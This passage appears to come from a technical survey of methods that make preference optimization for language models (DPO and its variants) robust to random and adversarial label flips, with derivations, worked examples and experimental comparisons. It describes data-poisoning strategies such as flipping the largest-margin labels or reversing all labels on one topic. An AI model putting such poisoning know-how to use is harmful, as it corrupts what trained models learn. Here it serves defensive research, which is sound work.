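The label hedge in TPO is the formula derived above, ℓ(m) + ε · max(m, 0). TPO's adversary can also change how common different groups of prompts are and slightly change the numerical representation of each prompt, with a separate limit on each kind of change. For a simplified class of policies, Jian and Yang proved that the learned parameters approach those that minimize the hedged loss on the whole population. The error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons in the smallest group, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many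 comparisons in that group.

Jian and Yang also tested TPO on poisoned data by flipping labels in the training set of a small Llama model and measuring its accuracy on clean comparisons. Every method got worse as the share of flipped labels rose. When the flips were random, a corrected loss did best, as expected. They also tried an attack that flipped the pairs with the largest margins according to the reward model that supplied the labels. Dr. DPO, described below, did well against this attack at low poisoning rates, and TPO did best at higher ones. This fits the theory, since a worst-case labeller also picks the pairs with the largest margins, although it would use the margins of the model being trained.

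Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, make the size of the hedge depend on how divided the labellers are. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs an estimate p of the share of labellers who prefer A, which may come from several votes or from another model. The adversary can move p up or down by at most

√(ρ · p(1 − p)),

where ρ sets the overall strength of the hedge. The resulting loss is the ordinary DPO loss plus this distance times the absolute reward gap, as long as the shifted share stays between 0 and 1. For p = 70% and ρ = 0.1, the adversary can choose any share between 55.5% and 84.5%. It picks 55.5%, which reduces the best reward gap from 0.85 to 0.22. Any preference weaker than about 65% becomes a tie.

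The formula takes little compute, and Kim and colleagues proved that its gradient is exact, whereas the robust DPO methods they compare it with rely on approximations. But the allowed distance is zero when p is 0 or 1, so DPO-PRO is the same as ordinary DPO when each pair has a single yes-or-no label, as in most preference datasets. It also gives no protection against an adversary who reverses a unanimous vote, because the reversed vote is still unanimous. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing yes-or-no labels first, replacing 1 with 1 − ε and 0 with ε. Without smoothing, DPO-PRO hedges against ambiguous preferences but not against a labeller who lies consistently.

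### Hedging against changes to whole comparisons

Other methods, which belong to distributionally robust optimization, allow the adversary to change the prompts and responses along with the labels. They minimize the worst expected loss over a set of distributions close to the one in the data. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimization models, stresses that what these methods protect against depends on the kind of set chosen as well as its size. Some popular sets protect against other changes in the data instead of wrong labels.

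*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) presents two such methods. The first uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Its adversary can change how much each comparison in the dataset counts, but can't alter the comparisons themselves. The worst weights are proportional to e^(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the loss on a comparison. A smaller τ gives a stronger hedge by shifting more weight to comparisons with high loss.

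In the earlier example of four labels with margins 3, 2, 0.5 and −1, setting τ = 1 raises the weight on the label that contradicts the model's prediction from a quarter of the total to half. At τ = 0.1, which Xu and colleagues used in one experiment, that label would get more than 99.9%.

Xu and colleagues designed the method for users whose preferences differ from those of the people who supplied the training data. It gives extra weight to comparisons that the model fits badly, which makes sense for that purpose because they may come from a neglected group. But flipped labels also fit badly, so the method gives them extra weight too. Its certificate doesn't cover flipped labels. If each pair appears only once, no reweighting of the dataset can turn a wrong label into the right one, so the true labels are outside the allowed set however large it is.

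The second method uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the adversary must move the data to turn one distribution into another. Its adversary can change the comparisons themselves. Solving this game exactly is impractical for a language model, so Xu and colleagues add to the DPO loss a penalty that grows with the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the input.

For both methods, they proved that the error in the policy's parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. They left open whether a better analysis would remove this difference. The error here is the distance to the parameters that minimize the hedged loss on the whole population. Those parameters can differ from the true ones, as the gap of 0.41 differs from 0.85, and the theorems don't limit by how much.

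In their largest experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the KL method scored as much as 75% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 62% with DPO. Its score was also higher on a mathematics test, at up to 24% compared with 3%, but lower on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, at 36% or less compared with 44%. They did not flip any labels in this experiment, and their DPO baseline looks weak. Jian and Yang trained the same model with DPO for one epoch, on preferences from the same reward model, and it scored 75.4% on IFEval and 19.5% on a similar mathematics test. The training data were not identical, but much of the KL method's gain may come from avoiding damage that a gentler DPO run would also have avoided.

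*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy moves first as leader and the adversary responds as follower, shifting the margins by up to ρ on average. The logistic loss has a slope of at most 1 in magnitude, so the adversary can raise the average loss by at most ρ. Chu and colleagues point out that if margins may take any value, the worst case raises it by exactly ρ, whatever the policy.

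Adding a constant to a loss doesn't move its minimum, so in the unrestricted case the hedged policy is the ordinary DPO policy. This undermines the method's theory, in which Chu and colleagues proved that their policy's regret (its shortfall from the best policy after a shift) is at most 2ρ. They contrast this with a regret for DPO that grows with the size of the shift, but that contrast can't hold when the two policies are identical. In practice, Chu and colleagues restrict the margins to a bounded range and replace the loss with a series of straight segments, so the model they train does differ from DPO's.

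The experiments started with 2,000 labelled comparisons, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model then labelled about 58,000 more itself. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, its answers beat GPT-4's in 24.4% of comparisons after adjustment for length, against 9.0% for DPO on the 2,000 labels alone. Most of that difference comes from the extra data, since self-labelling without a hedge gave a win rate of 19.8%. Adding a hedge of ρ = 0.05 raised it to 23.2%.

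Chu and colleagues also flipped a quarter of the initial labels. The Mistral model's win rate fell from 26.9% to 19.7%, while a Llama model's rose from 33.3% to 43.7%. They suggest that the noise acted as regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. The ten-point improvement could also mean that results vary a lot between runs. They didn't test an unhedged method on the flipped labels, so we can't tell whether the hedge helped.

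An earlier method, Dr. DPO, has a similar name but the opposite effect. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, also let the weights of the comparisons vary within a KL limit, and describe the result as protection against the worst case. But their formula chooses the weights that make the recorded labels most likely under the model, which is the best case for the learner. The loss is

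−β′ · ln(average of σ(m)^(1/β′)),

and it gives each comparison a weight proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′). A smaller β′ reduces the influence of labels that the model disagrees with, and a very large one gives back ordinary DPO. This makes Dr. DPO a way of discounting suspect labels, closer to trimming than to hedging.

The next table compares the rules on the same four labels by how strongly each label pushes its own margin up during training. A negative number means that training pushes the margin down.

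| Rule | m = 3 | m = 2 | m = 0.5 | m = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Hedge on each label, ε = 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Hedge against one flip anywhere | −0.95 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| KL-robust DPO, τ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 1.45 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

KL-robust DPO doubles the influence of the last label, while Dr. DPO cuts it by more than half. Dr. DPO is therefore better if the label is wrong, and KL-robust DPO is better if the label is correct and comes from a minority that the model has neglected.

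### Is hedging too timid?

A common objection is that hedging wastes good labels when most of them are right. Kim and colleagues raise it against methods that hedge over whole comparisons, because the adversary can put weight on prompts and responses that would rarely occur. Hedging only the labels avoids that problem but still has a drawback.

If 70% of honest labels favour A, a hedge of ε = 0.1 on each label lets the adversary switch a tenth of A's votes to B. The observed 70% then counts as 63%, and the reward gap falls from 0.85 to 0.53. Starting from equal probabilities, a policy trained to the optimum on that gap with β = 0.1 would produce A about 200 times for each B. Without the hedge, the ratio would be about 4,800 to one, but few users would notice the difference. The loss is more serious for weak preferences, because any majority below 56% becomes a tie and the policy learns nothing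 from it.

Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Phi-3-mini, on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using a reward model to simulate the preferences. Before training, they randomly flipped 30% or 60% of the preferences. The table shows how often the same reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the dataset's preferred answer.

| Method | No flips | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.6 |
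|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

On clean preferences, the version of DPO-PRO with the strongest hedge scored 2.6 points below DPO, which supports the objection, but the version with the weakest hedge scored 2.8 points above it. That gain is less secure because the same version scored half a point below DPO when GPT-4o mini judged the answers instead. Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO beat the other methods at every noise level on the reward-model measures, but with 30% of labels flipped, both DPO and Dr. DPO did better than all three versions of DPO-PRO.

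DPO-PRO's clearest win is at a flip rate of 60%, where learning little from the labels is an advantage because more than half of them are wrong. At that rate, a true preference of any strength appears as a share of between 40% and 60% of the labels. With ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO treats every share between 35% and 65% as a tie, so its loss is smallest when the model doesn't change. Its score of 24.1% should therefore be close to the model's score before preference training.

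The differences were larger in a second experiment, in which a language model wrote rules for deciding which women in an Indian maternal health programme should receive calls from health workers, and another model judged the outcomes. Without flips, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO only 35.3%. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. The result without flips is the strongest evidence in these experiments that hedging can be too conservative. But the theory doesn't explain why a hedged method would improve by 29 points when someone corrupts its labels, so part of the gap between the methods in both conditions is probably noise in the evaluation.

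Other experiments also suggest that the performance lost by hedging depends on the size of the hedge. Chu and colleagues got their best results at ρ = 0.01 and found that performance fell when they raised it to 0.1. Jian and Yang ran TPO on a small Qwen model with only its label hedge switched on. Its average accuracy was 1.2 points lower than DPO's when test preferences matched the training data, and 0.4 points higher when the preferences had shifted. Xu and colleagues found that DPO did best when test preferences were close to its training preferences, and that their robust methods did better as the preferences moved away.

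A small hedge therefore has little effect on training, but it also gives weak protection. With ε = 0.01 on each label, only majorities below 50.5% become ties. An adversary who can flip 1% of the whole dataset, however, could reverse every label on a topic that makes up 1% of it. The true labels would then be outside the allowed set, because the hedge limits each label to at most a 1% chance of being wrong.

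## Losses that withstand random flips

The hedges described so far guard against a labeller who picks the most damaging labels to change. Random mistakes distort the average loss in a predictable way, so a developer can cancel the distortion or choose a loss that ranks models the same way with or without it. Both methods come from classification, where a model only has to learn which answer is right. A reward model also has to learn how much better one response is than another, and the two methods give very different results on that task.

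### Cancelling the flips on average

Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues proposed the first method in 2013. For a flip rate ε below one-half,

corrected loss = [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the honest label has margin m. With probability 1 − ε the record keeps that label, and the numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m). With probability ε the record has the opposite label, and the numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ(−m) − εℓ(m). Weighting the two numerators by their probabilities and adding them cancels the ℓ(−m) terms and gives ℓ(m) the coefficient (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves ℓ(m), the loss on the honest label.

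For the logistic loss, ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, so the formula simplifies to

corrected loss = ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε).

The hedged loss adds εm when m is positive, so the two methods move margins in opposite directions. For ε = 0.1 the values are:

| Margin | Ordinary loss | Hedged loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.38 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.51 | −0.62 |

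The correction raises margins because random flips pull the observed preference toward a tie. In the earlier example, flips at ε = 0.1 make a 70% preference look like 66%. The ordinary loss then gives a reward gap of 0.66, the hedged loss lowers it to 0.38, and the corrected loss restores the true gap of 0.85.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the corrected loss to preferences and called the method robust DPO, or rDPO. They showed that it adds the same constant, ε/(1 − 2ε), to each label's push on its own margin. The constant is 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and 2 at ε = 0.4, which is twice the largest push the ordinary loss can exert.

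Because this extra push never fades, the corrected loss has no lower limit. At m = 100 and ε = 0.1 it is −12.5. When a pair has many labels, those favouring B offset the push, and the two balance at the right gap. But if all ten labels on a pair favour A, correcting for a 10% flip rate implies that (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.2) = 112.5% of honest labellers prefer A, and no finite gap is large enough. The same problem arises in most datasets, where each pair has only one label. If a model is flexible enough to fit each pair separately, training will keep raising all the margins, including those of the flipped labels. The ordinary loss also favours ever larger margins on such data, but its push fades as they grow. The correction therefore depends on a model that pools information across pairs, a limit on the parameters or early stopping.

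Other losses still have a minimum after correction. IPO, a variant of DPO, uses the squared loss (m − 1/2)², which pulls every margin m toward 0.5. The corrected loss is m² − m/(1 − 2ε) + 1/4, which has its minimum at m = 0.625 when ε = 0.1.

Correcting a loss can also destroy its convexity, the bowl shape that prevents training a linear model from getting stuck in a poor solution. This happens to the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which some preference methods use. The logistic loss stays convex because the correction only subtracts a linear term. Van Rooyen and Williamson generalized this to losses that are the sum of a convex part that doesn't depend on the label and a linear part that does, since only the linear part needs correcting.

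The correction also depends on the assumed flip rate. In the example above, where the true rate is 0.1, assuming ε = 0.2 gives a gap of 1.19, and assuming 0.3 gives 2.20. At 0.34, which is B's share of the recorded votes, the gap becomes infinite. Guessing too low does less harm, since assuming no flips gives the ordinary estimate, a gap of 0.66. Because honest disagreement makes ε hard to estimate from preference data, it is better to guess low.

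Even with the right ε, the correction adds variance. On a label with margin m, random flips give the corrected loss a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)) · |m|/(1 − 2ε). At m = 2, the standard deviation is 0.75 for ε = 0.1 and 4.9 for ε = 0.4, while the loss without flips is only 0.13.

More data reduces this noise. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the error in rDPO's parameters is at most proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where n is the number of comparisons and d the number of parameters. Their theorem requires a known ε, Bradley–Terry preferences, bounded parameters and a policy whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. If the starting model's responses also vary in every direction of the feature space, which is a form of coverage, the suboptimality gap shrinks at the same rate. Matching the guarantee for clean labels then takes 1/(1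 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which is 1.6 times at ε = 0.1 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. For neural networks in general, their bound includes a term that doesn't vanish as the dataset grows.

### Losses that need no flip rate

Brendan van Rooyen, Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson (2015) and Aritra Ghosh, Himanshu Kumar and P. Shanti Sastry (2017) studied losses that work without knowledge of ε. A loss is symmetric if its values at m and −m add up to the same constant K for every m. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.88 at m = −2.

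If the honest label has margin m, the expected loss on the recorded label is

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + ε(K − ℓ(m)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK.

Averaged over the dataset, a model's expected loss on flipped labels is (1 − 2ε) times its loss on honest labels, plus a constant that is the same for every model. Flips therefore shrink the differences between models but don't change which one is best. The logistic loss lacks this property because its values at m and −m add up to 1.39 at m = 0 but 5.01 at m = 5, so flips penalize confident models more than cautious ones.

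The derivation assumes the same flip rate ε for every pair. If the rate varies, each pair has weight 1 − 2ε(x), so a model that can't fit every pair will fit the cleaner ones at the expense of the noisier ones. If an adversary flips more than half the labels on a topic, the weight is negative and the model learns the opposite of the honest preference.

Symmetry is also hard to combine with convexity. A symmetric loss ℓ(m) equals K − ℓ(−m), which is concave if ℓ is convex, and only a straight line is both. This leaves the "unhinged" loss, 1 − m, up to scaling. The corrected logistic loss is the ordinary logistic loss plus ε/(1 − 2ε) times the unhinged loss, apart from a constant, so rDPO comes closer to a symmetric loss as ε approaches one-half.

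All other symmetric losses are non-convex. At a margin of m = −5, the gradient of the sigmoid loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.007, compared with 0.993 for the logistic loss. The small gradient is useful if the label is wrong, but it also means that a model that starts out confidently mistaken will learn almost nothing from correct labels.

Random label flips do not always cancel out when a model is trained with an ordinary convex loss. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved this in 2008 for convex losses that fall toward zero as the margin grows, which include the logistic loss. For any such loss and any flip rate ε between 0 and one-half, they constructed a dataset that a linear rule classifies perfectly before the flips, but on which minimizing the loss after the flips gives a rule that is wrong on half the examples.

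A similar example works for comparisons. Suppose a reward model scores a response by a weighted sum of two features, and honest labellers always agree. Four comparisons are equally common, and the second and third columns give the preferred response's advantage on each feature. The weights (1, 0) get all four right. With many labels and ε = 0.1, the ordinary logistic loss has its minimum at the weights (2.3, 18.8), which get the last two wrong.

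| Comparison | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Margin with weights (1, 0) | Margin with weights (2.3, 18.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Second | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Third and fourth | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.16 |

Without flips, the first weight could grow until all four margins were large. With flips, too large a margin on the first comparison increases the expected loss, so the first weight stops at 2.3. Raising the second weight then reduces the total loss, because the loss on the second comparison falls by more than the loss on the other two rises. Minimizing the corrected loss would get all four comparisons right, as would minimizing the unhinged loss with a cap on the size of the weights.

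Long and Servedio's result requires a model too limited to fit each pair separately, and a dataset built to make the loss fail. It doesn't show that typical preference data will cause this failure. A large language model is far more flexible than a model with two weights, but developers who train only a new last layer on fixed features are fitting a linear model.

### Limits for every learner

Random flips slow learning but don't stop it. For classification, van Rooyen and Williamson proved that the error above the best possible still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Flips raise the number of labels needed by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) in their lower bound, which holds for any algorithm, and by ((1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε))² in their upper bound, which the corrected loss achieves. At ε = 0.1 these factors are 1.25 and 1.27, and at ε = 0.4 they are 5 and 9. Each factor compares one bound with another, so neither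 is the exact increase in labels needed. For pairs close to a tie, measuring the preference takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, as in Chowdhury and colleagues' theorem.

Van Rooyen and Williamson also use their bounds to decide which labels to buy. By their lower bound, labels with a 20% flip rate are better value than labels with a 5% flip rate if they cost less than two-thirds as much. For near ties, they would have to cost less than 44% as much.

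When the flip rate varies between examples, some of the error may be impossible to remove. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves that the worst-case error has a lower bound proportional to the noise level, and that ordinary training, which treats the labels as correct, matches this bound up to a constant.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, made this more precise by defining relative signal strength. For two classes, it is the observed probability's distance from one-half divided by the honest probability's distance. It is zero if the two probabilities favour different answers. When flips turn a 70% preference into 66%, the strength is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. With random flips at rate ε, it is 1 − 2ε on every example.

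Suppose the signal strength exceeds t on all but a share s of examples. Zhu and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any learner's excess error (its error above the best possible) is at least s/2 plus a term proportional to 1/(t√n). A learner that ignores the noise and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels has an excess error of at most s plus a similar term, so ignoring the noise is nearly minimax-optimal. The bounds differ (s/2 versus s) because the lower bound allows for a learner that knows which examples have a weak signal and guesses at random on them.

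The upper bound requires a set of candidate rules that isn't too complex and includes the best rule for the noisy labels. It also applies to a learner that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, which is usually too slow in practice. It therefore doesn't contradict Long and Servedio, whose result concerns the convex losses that people minimize instead. Still, Zhu and colleagues didn't correct for label errors and got state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-N, a set of images with real human labelling errors, by fitting a linear classifier to features that a network had learned without labels.

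For preferences, the theorem covers only which response wins. An adversary who reverses the majority on a topic reduces that topic's signal strength to zero, so the whole topic counts toward s.

### The order of rewards and their size

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced DPO's logistic loss with symmetric losses in a method called SymPO. They proved that, with unlimited data, minimizing a common symmetric loss on randomly flipped labels ranks responses by their true reward. They assumed that the honest majority prefers the response with the higher reward, and that every pair of responses has some chance of being compared.

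They also proved that the optimal policy for any reward that ranks responses correctly gets more true reward than the reference model, provided that the reference model can produce every response and the responses aren't all equally good. The factor e^(r/β) in the optimal policy moves probability from worse responses to better ones. However, the policy could still be far from the best one.

SymPO's theory also allows the flip rate to depend on whether the first or second response is better, by the shuffling argument described earlier. That argument doesn't cover one of Nishimori and colleagues' examples, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3's, regardless of quality. This annotator's errors depend on which model wrote the answer. Shuffling the responses doesn't remove that dependence, so a reward model could learn to favour GPT-4's style.

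With the ordinary logistic loss, random flips can put rewards in the wrong order even with unlimited data. Suppose A's true reward is 3 above B's, while D's is 1.4 above B's and C's is 1.4 above D's, so C is 2.8 above B. Labellers compare only A with B, C with D, and D with B. If each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.1, the fitted gaps are 1.83 between A and B and 1.055 for each of the other two pairs. This puts C 2.11 above B, and so above A, because the flips shrink one large gap more than two small gaps of nearly the same total size.

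The corrected loss restores the gaps of 3 and 2.8 and the right order. A symmetric loss doesn't help here, because it recovers only which option wins each comparison, and both A and C rank above B. It can order A and C only if labellers compare them directly, which is why SymPO's theorem assumes that every pair can come up. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible pairs, so the reward model has to generalize to the rest.

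Symmetric losses discard the size of the preference. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *ROPO* that the sigmoid loss is lowest when the model gives the majority's choice a probability of 1, with or without flips. The loss therefore pushes the model towards the same probability for a 51% preference as for a 99% preference, although training usually stops well before either margin becomes very large.

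The size of the reward gap matters when training trades reward against distance from the reference model. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, training on the true gap of 0.85 gives a policy that produces A about 4,800 times for each B. If flips shrink the fitted gap to 0.66, the ratio is about 760 to 1, and at the sigmoid loss's minimum the policy never produces B. The optimal policy also moves furthest from the reference model on prompts where the reward gaps are large. If all the gaps were equal, it would move as far for a slight preference about tone as for a strong one about safety.

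A developer can undo some of the shrinkage by lowering β instead of correcting the loss. Flips at ε = 0.1 multiply reward gaps near zero by 0.8, so lowering β by 20% gives the same policy as clean labels would. But the same flips multiply a gap of 3 by 0.61, so no single β corrects both weak and strong preferences.

Liang and colleagues keep some information about size by mixing the two losses. In their main experiments, the sigmoid loss has 14 times the weight of the logistic loss. At m = −5, a label then pushes its margin up by 0.27, compared with 0.99 in ordinary DPO. They add that the softer probabilities the logistic part favours might help avoid discrimination against minorities.

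### Tests on language models

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and they kept only pairs in which one review was clearly more positive. They flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels. After 1,000 steps, rDPO's average reward was 0.99, the same as DPO's on clean labels, while DPO on the flipped labels scored 0.88 and label smoothing scored 0.83. When they trained a separate reward model first, the corrected loss scored 0.94 and the ordinary loss scored 0.78.

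This test suits the corrected loss because the more positive review always won before the flips, so larger margins were always better. On Anthropic's dialogue data, without added flips, rDPO improved a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate by 51.2% over the starting model, and DPO improved it by 45.8%. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε and reported the best, 0.1, so some of rDPO's lead may come from tuning.

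Nishimori and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for one epoch on 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets and gave rDPO the true rate of added flips. GPT-4o mini judged the answers against reference responses. The table shows the average win rates over ten sets of generated answers.

| Method | HH-RLHF, no flips | HH-RLHF, ε = 0.4 | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, ε = 0.4 |
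|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Label smoothing | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| SymPO, sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss did better than DPO in all four columns. On UltraFeedback it was 3 points ahead without added flips, so withstanding those flips explains only part of its 5.2-point lead at ε = 0.4. Errors already in the dataset may explain some of the rest. They would also make the "true" rate given to rDPO too low. The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2026), describes SymPO's performance at high noise as "competitive or higher" compared with existing robust methods.

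The differences were larger in a synthetic test with pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher reward. At ε = 0.4, a network trained with the logistic loss picked the larger digit 58.3% of the time, and one trained with the sigmoid loss 68.8%. The unhinged loss reached 61.6%, but it scored only 77.7% without flips, 12 points below the logistic loss. Training ran for 100 passes over the data, long enough for a network to memorize wrong labels. The sigmoid loss's advantage may therefore come mostly from giving little weight to labels that contradict the model. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't cover this effect.

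Liang and colleagues' full method also filters out suspect comparisons, but they tested the mixed loss separately by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. With the mixed loss, the win rate fell from 89.2% without flips to 86.3% at ε = 0.4. With DPO it fell from 90.6% to 82.7%, and with rDPO it fell from 87.0% to 83.2%, so rDPO was barely better than DPO at ε = 0.4. The DPO figure without flips came from a published model that they hadn't trained, so it is weak evidence that the mixed loss does worse on clean data.

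Ordinary losses can also do well if training is short and the preference is easy to learn. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies DPO, IPO and a hinge-loss method after a limited number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. It assumes that the model's representations of prompts form two clusters of equal size, each concentrated around its own direction, and that the clusters have opposite preferences between two one-word responses. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the share of new comparisons that the model gets wrong stays close to zero until ε is nearly one-half. The gap between one-half and the ε at which this result stops holding shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

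The guarantee depends heavily on how tight the clusters are. With 512 dimensions and a concentration of 1, the bound on the error is proportional to e^(−34). With a concentration of 1/8, it is proportional to e^(−0.75), or 0.47, which is too large to be useful.

Im and Li checked the pattern by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on statements that express particular attitudes. Accuracy held up to higher flip rates for "willingness to make acausal trades", whose two clusters were far apart, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", whose clusters were closer together. The separation between the clusters also depends on the model. It was widest in a version of the 8-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions, which withstood flips best, and narrowest in a 3-billion-parameter model, which did worst. Im and Li suggest measuring the separation before training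 and using a robust method if it is small.

The theorem can't hold in general when each label has its own flip probability and ε is replaced by the average, although they expect it to. Suppose the two clusters lie at right angles, and an adversary flips 80% of the labels in one and none in the other. The average is 40%, but the model would learn the wrong preference for the first cluster and get half of all comparisons wrong.

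## Finding, absorbing or reversing suspect labels

A hedged loss assumes the worst about each label. Other methods favour the reward model when a label contradicts it, and they drop the label, absorb the disagreement or reverse the label. In the earlier example of four labels with margins 3, 2, 0.5 and −1, an adversary with one flip would reverse the label at 3. A learner that may drop one label would drop the one at −1, which lowers the total loss from 1.96 to 0.65.

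These methods assume that honest labels are the ones a reward model can fit. An adversary can try to evade them by choosing wrong labels that look plausible, but a label that the model already fits by a large margin has little influence on the result. Wrong labels that are harder to detect therefore do less damage, and for some of the methods this tradeoff is enough to prove a guarantee.

### Dropping the least likely labels

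Trimmed maximum likelihood drops the share α of comparisons that fit worst. It chooses the reward model and the comparisons to keep together:

minimize over reward models and over sets S of (1 − α)n comparisons: the sum of ℓ(m) over S.

There are too many sets of comparisons to try them all, so the usual algorithm alternates between two steps. Given a reward model, it keeps the (1 − α)n comparisons with the largest margins, which are also the most likely under that model. It then fits a new reward model to those comparisons and repeats both steps, so a comparison dropped in one round can return in the next. It stops when the fit barely improves. Neither step can make the fit worse, but the final fit may not be the best possible.

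In *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022) proved that the solution is nevertheless close to the truth if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights are bounded in size, and extreme feature values are at least as rare as in a bell curve. The adversary may read the whole dataset before choosing which labels to change, but the fraction it changes, α, must be below some small constant. With enough data, the error in the weights is at most proportional to α · ln(1/α), and no method can guarantee better than proportional to α. Cutting α from 1% to 0.1% makes the bound 6.7 times smaller.

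The proof compares the corrupted labels the algorithm keeps with the honest ones it drops. Suppose an adversary has corrupted 10 of 100 labels and the algorithm drops 10 comparisons. If it keeps four corrupted labels, it must have dropped four honest ones. Because it keeps the best-fitting comparisons, each corrupted label it kept fits at least as well as each honest label it dropped. Few honest labels fit very badly, so the corrupted labels it kept can't fit very badly either, and this limits how far they can shift the weights.

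The theorem is consistent with the earlier example in which an adversary hid the preference on a whole topic. If a weight mattered only for a topic with 1% of the comparisons, its feature would be zero on the other 99% and large on that topic, which violates the condition on extreme values. The guarantee covers weights that affect many comparisons.

Mandal and colleagues apply the algorithm to preferences and base their guarantees for policies on the resulting reward estimate. They start with all weights at zero, which gives every label a probability of one-half, so the first set of kept comparisons is arbitrary. Their experiments are limited to a preliminary simulation of a grid world with linear rewards.

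Trimming hurts the estimate when the labels it drops are honest minority votes. Suppose again that 70 of 100 labels favour A and the algorithm drops 10, all of them votes for B. That leaves 70 against 20, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0.85 to 1.25. If the labels were clean, the new estimate is 0.40 too high. If an adversary had flipped ten labels to help A, the true gap is 0.41 and the new estimate is 0.84 too high, whereas the minimax estimate would be off by 0.49. If the algorithm drops 30 labels, it removes every vote for B and the fitted gap becomes infinite.

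### When the first fit is wrong

Trimming can also discard the correct labels and keep the wrong ones. Suppose honest labellers always prefer the answer with fewer factual errors, and a reward model has a single weight, the reward for each error avoided. The two answers differ by one error in 80 comparisons and by ten errors in another 20. An adversary reverses the labels on those 20.

An ordinary logistic fit to all 100 labels gives a weight of −0.13, so the model rewards errors. The 20 wrong labels outweigh the 80 correct ones because each involves a difference ten times as large. At this weight, the correct labels have a margin of −0.13 and the wrong ones have a margin of 1.3. The algorithm therefore drops 20 correct labels, and the next fit gives a weight of −0.16. It drops 20 correct labels again, the weight stays the same, and the algorithm stops. It never drops the 20 wrong labels,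 which would have let the model fit the other 80 almost perfectly.

Starting from zero weights, as Mandal and colleagues do, would help only if the arbitrary first trim removed at least 13 of the 20 wrong labels. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring α to be small. If the adversary had reversed only five of those 20 labels, the first weight would have been positive, and trimming five comparisons would have removed exactly the five with reversed labels.

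### Absorbing a label's error

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every comparison but give each one a shift δ that can excuse its label. Their method, R3M, minimizes the average of

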